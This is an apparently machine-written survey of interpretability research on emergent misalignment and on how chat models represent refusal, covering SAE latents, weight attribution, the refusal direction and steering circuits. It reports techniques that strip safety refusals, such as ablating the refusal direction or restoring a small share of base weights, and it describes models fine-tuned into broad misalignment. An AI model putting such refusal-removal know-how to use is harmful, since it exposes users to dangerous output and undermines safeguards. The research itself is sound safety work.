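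The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" latent, which in pretraining text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Six of the others were related to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones likely to give it. Those characters also behave badly in other situations, which would explain why the misalignment is broad.

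The toxic persona latent was also an early sign of misalignment, becoming more active with as little as 5% incorrect training data, when the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers had first identified the latent in models they knew were misaligned. In a partial test of a blind search, they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic latents were in the top 100, but testing their causal effect by steering would still require knowing which behaviour to grade.

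They acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case because the behaviour was known and prominent, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. Even here, ranking latents by increase in activation was a rough guide to causes. The toxic persona latent ranked 10th and the other nine ranged from 31st to 573rd, so a shorter list of candidates would have missed several of them.

A list of increases also misses anything that training suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, applies the same search to the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The latent with the largest fall was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's messages. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested and left the answers coherent. But subtracting many of the latents that restored alignment did little to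 make the original model misaligned. These latents seem to protect against misalignment, unlike the persona latents, which produce it.

### Attributing a bad answer within one model

The latents that change most between two models do not necessarily cause the behaviour, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared two answers from one model instead. They sampled the model repeatedly on the same prompt until it had given both a misaligned answer and an acceptable one, then looked for the latents that contributed more to the misaligned answer than to the acceptable one.

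For a given answer, let $L$ be its log-loss, which is high when the model finds the answer unlikely. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ at prompt token $t$, $a_t$ the activation there, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. The estimated rise in loss from replacing the latent's projection with its average is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

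The method averages this score over the prompt's tokens, then subtracts the average for the acceptable answer from the average for the misaligned one. If a latent's projection is 2 above average and the slope for the misaligned answer is −0.3, the score is +0.6, since removing the latent would make that answer less likely. A slope of +0.1 for the acceptable answer gives −0.2. The difference of 0.8 marks the latent as favouring misalignment.

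One comparison used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. The 100 latents with the largest differences included more that could steer towards or away from misalignment than the 100 chosen by comparing activations in two models, and their average effect was larger. The same held for 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, a latent related to provocative and extreme language ranked first and had the strongest steering effect.

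Dupre la Tour and Mossing thus needed only one model to rank the latents, although they used a separate aligned model to test whether adding a latent could cause the behaviour. Their method needs a model that misbehaves only sometimes, because a chat model that refuses a harmful request every time provides no second answer to compare.

Attribution within the fine-tuned model finds latents that favour a bad answer, but some of them may have worked the same way before fine-tuning. Comparing the two models' activations shows which latents changed, but not which ones matter for the answer. Finding out what training changed and whether the change affects the behaviour requires both models and the gradient.

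### Attributing the change in the weights

Activation scores show where a change acts, but scoring the weight changes can also show where training made it. By analogy with attribution patching, the first-order effect of restoring a group of weights to their base values would be $(W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{chat}}) \cdot \nabla_W m$. The effect of restoring many groups together can be quite different from the sum of these estimates.

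Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, therefore learn the ranking by training. They score rows of the weight matrices, such as the vector of weights through which one MLP neuron reads the residual stream, along with the LayerNorm vectors. A mask sets each unit's weights somewhere between its two versions:

$$W_i(\alpha_i) = W_i^{\text{chat}} + \alpha_i\,(W_i^{\text{base}} - W_i^{\text{chat}})$$

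A value of 0 keeps the chat weights and a value of 1 restores the base weights. Training learns one score $s_i$ per unit and leaves the model's own weights alone:

1. Start with every score at zero.
2. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of units to restore.
3. Set $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and the constant $c_k$ makes the mask values sum to $k$.
4. Run the mixed model, measure the loss and use its gradient to update the scores.
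5. Repeat with a new budget.

With three units that score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 raises them to 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones, and one ranking works for every size. The final test restores the top $k$ units completely and leaves the rest unchanged.

Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, the method's expected scores match a weighted form of integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift. Further steps can account for how units interact. Applied to activations instead of weights, the method leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Because CPR rewards circuits that outperform the model, this doesn't mean that these circuits describe the model nearly three times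 as well.

They also used the method to examine emergent misalignment and simpler, similar cases, such as a model that learned to answer French prompts in German and then answered English ones in German too. Applying about 0.1% of the weight change recovered nearly all of the improvement in loss on held-out examples. In some cases, an even smaller share preserved the trained behaviour and almost eliminated its spread to other prompts. But when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, the narrow and broad effects appeared together as they added more of the change. It is therefore not always possible to keep the narrow effect and leave out the broad one.

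### How far refusal localises

Refusal has no single correct token, so Arora and colleagues had a judge model grade whole responses and learned the scores by reinforcement learning. They compared the base and chat versions of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Restoring 2% of the smaller model's weights and 1% of the larger one's removed nearly all refusals on a separate set of harmful requests. As a comparison, they ranked the units with expected gradients, which averages gradients at random points between the two sets of weights. The table gives the accuracy on maths problems and on following instructions:

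| | 1B, maths | 1B, instructions | 8B, maths | 8B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 29.5% | 48.6% | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| Restored units from the learned ranking | 28.5% | 46.2% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| Restored units from expected gradients | 10.5% | 35.1% | 76.5% | 47.5% |

Both rankings found weights that refusal depends on, but only the learned one largely separated them from weights that other skills need.

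The selected weights may not be the ones through which training created refusal. The edited models refused even less often than the base models did when prompted to act as helpful assistants, and undoing part of the training would not normally make a model refuse less than it did before training. Because the search rewarded compliance, it may have found a mixture of old and new weights that suppresses refusal better than either complete set does.

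A small set of weights can also be scattered across the network. In the 1B model, the selected units showed little pattern, except that slightly fewer were in the early layers. In the 8B model, they were concentrated in one band of layers in the first half of the network and in the weights that produce the attention heads' value vectors, and almost none were in the token embeddings. With only one model of each size, the difference may come from size or from how the two were trained. Even in the 8B model, the result narrows down where to look but doesn't show what the selected weights compute.

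## Finding the features that lead to refusal

To explain how a model comes to refuse a harmful request, researchers search its activations for features with a recognisable meaning, such as a dangerous topic, and test whether those features cause the refusal. Attribution patching can rank the candidate features, but it needs a metric with a useful gradient, and refusal is hard to measure with a single number.

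### Measuring refusal

A refusal spans many tokens and has no fixed wording. Some refusals open with phrases, such as "I understand", that can also begin a helpful answer. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in ways other than harmfulness, so comparing them doesn't isolate refusal.

The cheapest metric looks only at the first token of the answer. If $P$ is the total probability of a chosen list of refusal openings, the log-odds of refusal are

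$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The logarithm keeps the gradient useful when a model is almost certain to refuse. At $P = 0.999$, adding a small amount to the logits of all the refusal openings raises $P$ by only about 0.001 times that amount, but it raises the log-odds by the full amount. However, this metric misses refusals that begin with unlisted wording or come after a few sentences.

An alternative is to measure how far an activation inside the model points along the refusal direction. This projection has a gradient and doesn't depend on the wording of the answer. It is also closer to the early layers than the output is, which should make linear estimates more accurate. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead uses cosine similarity to the direction, which ignores the activation's length. Both measures depend on how well the direction captures refusal.

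Judging the whole answer comes closest to measuring what we want to know, but it requires generating text and gives no gradient, because the judge is outside the model and reads sampled words. Judges also make mistakes. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) intervened on a model strongly enough to make some of its answers incoherent. Searching for stock refusal phrases counted these answers as compliance, and Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, also misjudged incoherent and irrelevant answers. The researchers chose a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which checks whether the answer does what the request asked. A common compromise is to search with a metric that is quick to compute and then test the result on whole answers.

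### The refusal direction

An early attempt, *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, used activation patching to trace refusal to six attention heads, and took the difference between each head's mean output on harmful and harmless instructions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the same difference in the whole residual stream to get the refusal direction. They averaged over 128 instructions of each kind, at one layer and one of the chat template's tokens after the instruction. If the harmful mean is (3, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), the refusal direction is (2, 0). Adding it to the activation (1, 2) gives (3, 2). Removing it from (3, 2) sets the component along that direction to zero, giving (0, 2).

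Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else. They did this for 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

They then tested the chosen directions on new prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction throughout the network greatly reduced the refusals, and a classifier judged many of the answers unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions as well.

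Removing the direction might stop refusals by damaging the model more broadly, so Arditi and colleagues also tested other abilities. In the largest model of each family, the removal changed scores on general knowledge, science and maths by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers suggest that this test overlaps with refusal because it includes questions on misinformation and stereotypes.

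These tests are good evidence that refusal in these models depends on the direction, but not that the direction represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or might not represent anything with a simple name. Their method compares harmful instructions with harmless ones, regardless of whether the model refuses them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* instead compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. This ties the direction more closely to behaviour, although the two sets can still differ in topic.

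### Why one direction is too simple

Later work found more than one direction that can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of these results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used gradients to find cones of directions, all of which can mediate refusal. A cone contains every direction one can make by adding positive amounts of a few basis directions. For example, if the basis is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone also contains (1, 1) and (3, 1). Removing one direction in an early layer can change another in a later layer, even if the two are at right angles, so they may not be separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also take nonlinear effects into account.

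Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed by intervention that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They took a harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the template tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, a model may represent the request as harmful even though it doesn't refuse.

People also use "refusal" for several different behaviours. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as if it had a body. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles.

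Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left the refusal rate at about 50%, where it had started. The other directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, with some producing warnings about safety or the law and others producing short expressions of confusion. Their refusal rates were so close to 100% that they would hide most other differences between them.

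Removing the directions showed larger differences. The table gives the share of refusals of harmful prompts that stopped, on a test set that mixes the categories:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (lowest to highest) | 1% to 74% | 14% to 39% | 0% to 14% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87% | 70% | 81% |

An example shows how the directions can have similar effects when added but not when removed. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, both of length 1. Two such directions, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the model refuses when the first coordinate, the shared part, is large, adding either direction causes a refusal. But removing the component along the first category's direction from (2, 0, 2), an activation from the second category, gives (1,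 −1, 2). Half of the shared part remains, so the model may still refuse. Averaging over many categories shrinks the separate parts and leaves mainly the shared one, so removing the average works much better. This may also be why Arditi and colleagues' single direction was so effective, since their harmful instructions came from four datasets.

The SAE latents that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma and Llama fit this account. A small core of latents was associated with refusal across the categories, while many others were specific to one or a few. Steering with ten latents per category had effects similar to steering with the full directions, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects. But Joad and colleagues examined only the token just before the answer, so their latents may represent a refusal the model is about to write rather than the features of the request that led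 to it.

### Ranking latents with attribution patching

Yeo and colleagues searched for refusal latents across the layers of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, by combining the refusal direction with attribution patching:

1. Compute the refusal direction. In every layer, keep the ten SAE latents whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to it. This leaves about 260 candidates in Gemma and 320 in Llama.
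2. Run the model on a harmful request to get the clean activations. Run it on the same request with the refusal direction removed to get the corrupted ones.
3. Multiply the change in each latent's strength by the gradient of the metric, averaged over ten points between the two runs. The metric is the probability of the corrupted run's first answer token minus the probability of "I", which usually opens a refusal.
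4. Average each latent's score over the tokens of the prompt and keep the 20 latents with the highest scores.
5. Change the strengths of those latents while the model writes a full answer, and have a classifier judge it.

Using the same request for both runs avoids the need for a matched prompt, but the search then relies on the refusal direction twice, once to choose the candidates and once to create the corrupted run.

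Reversing the contributions of the selected latents led both models to comply with harmful requests, and setting the latents to positive values led both to refuse harmless ones. Neither part of the method was reliable alone. Choosing latents only by their similarity to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma.

Attribution patching without the filter did poorly because the metric compares only two possible first tokens. If the corrupted run begins with "Here", a latent that affects the choice between "I" and "Here" can score highly even if it is unrelated to refusal. In Gemma, many of the top latents were about creativity or programming syntax.

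Yeo and colleagues also tried the latents whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Changing these lowered Gemma's accuracy on maths problems from 62.2% to 23.2%, whereas the combined method lowered it only to 60.1%.

The main experiment selected and tested the latents on the same prompts, so it doesn't show how well one set of latents works on new requests. Reversing a latent's contribution is also a stronger intervention than removing it. If a latent normally adds 2 to the activation along some direction, removing it leaves 0 and reversing it leaves −2. The tests therefore show that the latents can control refusal, but probably overstate how much an ordinary refusal depends on them.

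### From harm to refusal

To see whether some of the latents represent harm and others refusal, Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for each of seven categories of harmful request. They treated the latents selected for all seven categories (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal latents, and the remaining latents in each category as harm latents.

Changing the refusal latents reduced refusals much more than changing the harm latents did, even when the harm latents came from the same category as the request. In Llama, changing the harm latents alone had little effect. They then suppressed the harm latents and measured the refusal latents on the template tokens at the end of the prompt:

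| Effect of suppressing | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm latents: fall in refusal latents | 48% | 51% |
| Random latents: fall in refusal latents | 5% | 19% |
| Harm latents: fall in the probability of "I" | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Random latents: fall in the probability of "I" | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This suggests that harm latents help activate refusal latents, which then make a refusal more likely. The comparison with random latents is weaker evidence than it seems, even though the random set was 100 times larger, because most SAE latents are inactive on any given prompt and scaling an inactive latent leaves it at zero. A better control would use random latents that were about as active as the harm latents.

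The labels are also approximate because they depend on how many categories share a latent rather than its meaning. Some of the "harm" latents, such as those for violence, legal terms and consequences, appeared in several categories. Yeo and colleagues speculate that there may be more steps between harm and refusal, such as recognising that something is illegal or has bad consequences.

The harm and refusal latents also behaved differently under jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues compared openly harmful requests, which the models refused, with disguised versions that they answered. In Llama, the disguise lowered the refusal latents by 40% and the harm latents by only 10%, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent harm without refusing. In Gemma, it lowered the refusal latents by 73% and the harm latents by 49%. Much of the fall in Gemma's harm latents was on the final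 template tokens, where these latents may influence refusal directly. Harm and refusal therefore seem easier to separate in Llama than in Gemma.

### What the filter can miss

Yeo and colleagues limit their search to latents that point in a similar direction to refusal, but a latent can cause a refusal without pointing that way. Suppose an early latent for disease writes along (0, 1), and a later MLP reads that direction and writes to the refusal direction, (1, 0). The latent's cosine similarity to the refusal direction is 0, so the filter would probably remove it before attribution patching could score it. Keeping ten latents in every layer makes such omissions less likely but still possible. Because the filter ranks latents by positive similarity, it can also leave out those that turn the refusal signal into words and those that suppress refusal.

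The SAEs also limit the search. Other researchers had trained them on the base models, and Gemma's SAEs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.86, which leaves about a quarter of the direction's squared length unexplained. Further training on conversations raised the similarity to 0.98. Yeo and colleagues left the reconstruction error out of the ranking, so the search couldn't show how much refusal depends on it.

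Scoring latents one at a time can also miss those that act only in combination. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* searches the same two models. It starts from latents close to the refusal direction, prunes them to a small set, and then fits a statistical model of the interactions between latents. Joad and colleagues cite evidence of "hydra" latents, which stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier ones. Like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, these would be easy to miss on an ordinary run.

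### Features upstream of the refusal direction

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for the early latents that such a filter may discard. They divide refusal into three stages. Early layers process the request, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn that signal into the words of a refusal. To study the first stage in Gemma 2 2B, they used the projection onto the refusal direction as their metric. With $R$ for that projection at the last token of the prompt, $x$ for an activation in an early layer and $d_i$ for the direction of latent $i$, the score is

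$$s_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

They summed the score over the prompt's tokens. If a latent's direction is (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.2, 0.9), the score is 0.9, even if that direction is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

They wrote three requests that the model answered but that they thought were close to the boundary of refusal. One asked about hugging someone, another about testing the effects of a new bacterium, and the third about getting paid by a client. The highest-scoring latents had meanings that made each request sound harmful:

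| Subject of the request | Latents that could cause a refusal |
|---|---|
| Hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| Testing a bacterium | Death, infectious disease |
| Getting paid by a client | Scams, concealment, fakes |

Adding one of these latents while the model read the prompt caused a refusal, although the latent for apocalypse, also among the top five for the bacterium, had to be added at a higher strength than the rest. The model's reasons for refusing also matched the latent. With the latent for scams, for example, it declined to explain how to scam people. Random latents had much smaller effects on the projection. For the hugging request, the latents with the most negative scores were about greetings, farewells and other friendly gestures.

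The researchers chose which latent to add, so the evidence that it causes refusals comes from the intervention, not from the model's explanation. This addresses a reader's objection that models often invent reasons for a refusal after they have begun it, which makes those reasons weak evidence of the cause. The matching reasons do show that the latent carries more than a general signal to refuse. Adding the refusal direction also caused refusals, but the reasons given were less closely tied to any of these themes.

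The model had answered all three requests, so the evidence is narrower than the title suggests. Like the slope ranking in KL attribution, the score finds concepts that would cause a refusal if added, not the ones behind a refusal that actually happened. Lee, Breck and Arditi expect the method to work less well on requests that a model already refuses, because the metric may be saturated there. In the comments on *Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, one of them calls the three prompts "very cherry-picked" and expects less interpretable results for requests far from the refusal boundary. They also looked at only one early layer, chosen arbitrarily.

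### The attribution graph of a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million sparse features to stand in for the model's MLPs. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how these features affected one another and the output, with error nodes for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. To study refusal, they worked backwards from the word "I", because Anthropic had trained the model to begin refusals with "I apologize".

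For a direct request for weapon instructions, the graph contains the following steps:

1. The name of the weapon activates features for weapons of that kind.
2. These combine with the verb "make" to activate features for making such a weapon, which activate others for requests about dangerous weapons.
3. Together with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, they activate general features for harmful requests and refusals.
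4. The general features make "I" more likely as the first word.

A single graph may reflect a quirk of one prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues also estimated the connections between features across many prompts. The features leading into a general harmful-request feature often represented particular kinds of harm and were active in ordinary text, not only in conversations. The general feature in turn connected to refusal features deeper in the model. In graphs for 200 harmful requests, several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused and were strongly connected to one another. Their directions formed several loose groups, which Lindsey and colleagues consider more consistent with a cone of directions than with a single refusal direction.

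Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning connects these to general features for harmful requests, which then trigger refusal. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features, which is some evidence for this. But a dictionary is unlikely to learn features for something that rarely appears in its training text, so the result may reflect the data more than the model. They also did not compare the connections before and after fine-tuning. Their account fits the evidence from *Feature Drift* that chat models reuse old features, but it has to allow for base models that already refuse some requests.

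Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar people in a different way. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default in conversations, and features for a familiar person or topic suppress them. Explaining this kind of refusal therefore requires finding the features that normally prevent it. When Lindsey and colleagues activated these familiarity features for an invented athlete, the model named a sport instead of declining to answer. They had to activate the features much more strongly than normal, which suggests that the graph shows only part of the mechanism.

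Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as successes chosen from that group. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, which is a larger limitation for explaining refusal. In one jailbreak, the model began to comply and then stopped at the start of a new sentence. When the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence but kept the attention patterns fixed, the model still refused. When they also let the attention patterns change, it continued to comply. The refusal depended on how attention heads moved information between tokens, which the graph does not explain.

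## Tracing the connections that carry refusal

Edge attribution can trace how refusal features connect to each other and to the words of the answer, which a list of features does not show. Researchers have mostly tried it on steering, in which they add or subtract the refusal direction while the model runs. Steering is convenient because it gives them a refusing run and a complying run on the same prompt. But the circuit they find carries the effect of the steering, and the model may use other connections when it refuses without any intervention.

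### Scoring edges over a whole answer

Most circuit studies explain the choice of a single token, whereas a refusal runs over many. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, extended EAP-IG to whole answers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B:

1. Generate answers with and without steering, and keep the prompts on which steering turned a refusal into compliance or the reverse.
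2. Run the model on the steered answer twice, once with steering and once without, so that both runs read the same words.
3. At each position, find the token that each run ranks highest. The metric is the logit of the steered run's token minus the logit of the unsteered run's token. Skip positions where the two tokens are the same.
4. Score every edge at the remaining positions, and average the scores over positions and answers.

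Suppose steering makes the model refuse a request for a soup recipe with the words "I cannot help". The method counts only the positions where steering changes the most likely next token. It counts the first position, where steering changes that token from "Here" to "I", and the position after "I", where steering changes it from "can" to "cannot". It skips the position after "I cannot", where the most likely token is "help" with or without steering.

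The gradient in each score is an average over ten steering strengths between zero and full. With $r$ for the steering vector, $h$ for the unsteered activations where it enters the network, and $T$ for the number of steps, the score is

$$s(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{steered}} - z_u^{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(h + \tfrac{t - 1/2}{T}\, r\right)$$

At each point on this path, the model processes the same real text with weaker steering, whereas ordinary EAP-IG uses blended embeddings that don't correspond to real text.

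Cheng and colleagues also ran the procedure on the unsteered answers and combined the scores from harmful and harmless prompts. The circuits were about as faithful when the metric compared the runs' whole probability distributions instead of two tokens. Both metrics respond to differences in style, such as a preference for "Sorry" over "Unfortunately", so some of the edges may have little to do with the decision to refuse.

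### How much of the network steering uses

Steering changes nothing before the layer where it enters, so only later edges can carry its effect. The table shows how many of them a circuit needed to reach a faithfulness of 85%:

| Model | Candidate edges | Edges needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

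The edges outside these circuits carried almost none of the effect. The circuits are small relative to the network, but 13,500 edges are too many for a person to inspect one by one. The prompts used to find and test the circuits came from the same two test sets, so the circuits may be less faithful on new kinds of request.

Cheng and colleagues then compared three ways of obtaining a steering vector in Gemma and Llama. The first took the usual difference between mean activations, and the other two used gradient descent to learn a vector, either from examples of the desired answers or from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but at least 90% of the edges in a small circuit found for one vector were typically also in a larger circuit found for another.

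This overlap measure can overstate similarity because it divides by the size of the smaller circuit. If a 300-edge circuit shares 285 edges with a 1,200-edge one, the overlap is 0.95, even though the larger circuit has 915 edges that the smaller one lacks. A better test is to steer with one vector through the circuit found for another. This preserved most of the faithfulness, whereas random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%.

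The three methods are not independent, however. Cheng and colleagues trained the learned vectors on examples of compliance with harmful requests, which they produced by steering with the difference of means. They also applied all three vectors at the same layer. The agreement therefore shows that different vectors can act through the same later connections, but not that three independent methods led to the same mechanism.

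### Attention patterns under steering

Steering could change where attention heads attend, through their queries and keys, or what they copy, through their values. Cheng and colleagues separated these effects by holding one part of the computation at its unsteered value while they steered the rest. They measured how much of the change in refusals disappeared, on average and across the three models and two sets of prompts:

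| Effect of steering that they blocked | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| On attention weights | 9% | 3% to 15% |
| On values, including changes from earlier layers | 64% | 47% to 96% |
| On values, direct effect of the vector only | 47% | 17% to 86% |
| On MLPs, direct effect of the vector only | 45% | 23% to 76% |

Steering therefore works mainly by changing what heads copy and what MLPs compute, and hardly depends on where heads attend. The edge scores are consistent with this, since few of the highest-scoring edges lead into queries or keys. These scores would be weak evidence on their own, because gradients tend to underestimate effects on saturated attention weights. But blocking steering's effect on attention weights doesn't rely on gradients, and it leads to the same conclusion.

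Between 50% and 56% of the highest-scoring edges for the difference-of-means vector lead into MLPs, although such edges make up only 2% to 7% of the candidates. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge not studying the MLPs closely, so a large part of the circuit remains unexplained. They looked in more detail at what the heads copy. Each head multiplies the steering vector by its own weights and adds the result to the residual stream. They compared these results with the model's vocabulary and found that some matched words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even when the steering vector itself matched no meaningful words. They chose the words by hand from the top 20 for each head.

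Attention weights play a small role partly because the steering added the same vector $r$ at every token. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so a head that attends to two tokens with weights 0.7 and 0.3 copies $0.7r + 0.3r = r$, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same result. Normalisation makes the amount vary a little between tokens but doesn't change the direction, so a head can pass on the steering vector wherever it attends.

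In an ordinary refusal, by contrast, the evidence of harm comes from particular words, and heads have to attend to those words to pass it on. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) compared sensitive prompts with matched controls and found a head that seems to do this. His experiments cover both harmful requests and Chinese political censorship. In Qwen3-8B, the head attended to the sensitive word on political prompts and to punctuation on the controls. When he disabled it, five of the six later heads he tested contributed less to refusal. In similar tests, so did three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma 2 2B.

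This head is a small part of a distributed mechanism. Replacing its activation on a sensitive prompt with its activation on the control prompt closed only 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts in Frank's metric, and disabling the corresponding head in Phi-4-mini stopped none of 30 refusals. Still, the head depends on where the model attends, and steering at every token largely bypasses that dependence.

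### Before and after the refusal direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, split the search at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They looked for the earlier edges that produce the activation's component along the refusal direction and the later edges that carry a change in this component to the answer.

They call the size of the component its coordinate. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and an activation $h$, the coordinate is $v \cdot h$. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ is (5, 5), the coordinate is 3 + 4 = 7. Adding −5$v$ to $h$ gives (2, 1), which lowers the coordinate to 2 without changing anything else.

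Each search has its own pair of runs:

| | Reconstruction circuit | Transmission circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rebuild the coordinate | Carry steering to the answer |
| Clean run | Ordinary run on a harmful prompt | Run steered away from refusal |
| Corrupted run | Same prompt, with the direction removed in every layer | Same text, without steering |
| Metric | The coordinate, summed over the prompt | Logit difference, as in Cheng and colleagues' method |
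| Edges | 699 of 260,956 (0.27%) | 8,000 of 194,117 (4.1%) |
| Faithfulness | 98.8% | 87.1% |
| Necessity | 93.9% | 99.7% |

Necessity, which checks that a circuit is complete, is the share of the gap that disappears when they corrupt only the circuit:

$$N = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{circuit corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The researchers tested the transmission circuit on full answers to 64 held-out harmful prompts. The model refused 98.4% of the prompts without steering and 3.1% with it. When steering could act only through the circuit, the model refused 9.4%, so the circuit carried 93% of the effect. Blocking the circuit during steering returned refusals to 98.4%. A random circuit of the same size carried none of the effect, and blocking it left refusals at 7.8%. With 64 prompts, one extra refusal changes a rate by 1.6 percentage points, so small differences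 mean little, but the differences between the transmission circuit and the random one are far too large to be chance.

### Restoring one coordinate

Even a faithful reconstruction circuit might affect refusal by some route other than the coordinate. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested this by damaging the earlier edges and repairing only the coordinate. They used the 3,000 highest-scoring edges from the same ranking, which is a different set from the connected 699-edge circuit. The metric was the log-odds that the answer opens with a refusal:

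| Condition | Mean log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 4.94 |
| The 3,000 edges corrupted | −9.73 |
| The 3,000 edges corrupted, coordinate restored | 4.10 |
| Random sets of edges corrupted | 4.55 to 4.70 |

Restoring the coordinate means setting it to its value from the ordinary run at every token of the prompt and leaving the rest of the damaged activation unchanged. This raised the log-odds by 13.83 out of the 14.68 that the damage had removed, a recovery of 94.2% (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%). Under this kind of damage, nearly everything the edges contribute to the opening of a refusal passes through this coordinate, a single number per token.

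The source of the corrupted values makes this result more likely, though. They come from a run in which the researchers removed the refusal direction from every layer, so the damaged edges mainly lack that direction and its consequences. Restoring the coordinate puts back much of what was missing. If the corrupted values came from a harmless prompt instead, the edges would also lose information about the topic and the kind of harm, and restoring one coordinate might recover less. The same concern applies to the 699-edge circuit. It shows how the model rebuilds the coordinate after the researchers remove the direction, which may differ from how the model first computes the coordinate from the words of a request.

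The restoration test also measures only how an answer opens, so it is unclear whether restoring the coordinate would bring back 94% of complete refusals. In a separate test on full answers, 20.3% were still refusals after the 3,000 edges were corrupted, although a mean log-odds near −10 would suggest almost none. Some answers may begin with other words and refuse later.

### One search or two

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested whether splitting the search helps by joining the 699-edge circuit to a later circuit and comparing the result with a single search from input to output. Both methods used the same corruption and the same metric, which was based on the opening of the answer. The later circuit had up to 10,000 edges and was specific to this corruption, separate from the 8,000-edge transmission circuit. The joined circuit passes on the whole activation at the split, not only the coordinate.

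| Total edges | Faithfulness, two stages | Faithfulness, single search |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |
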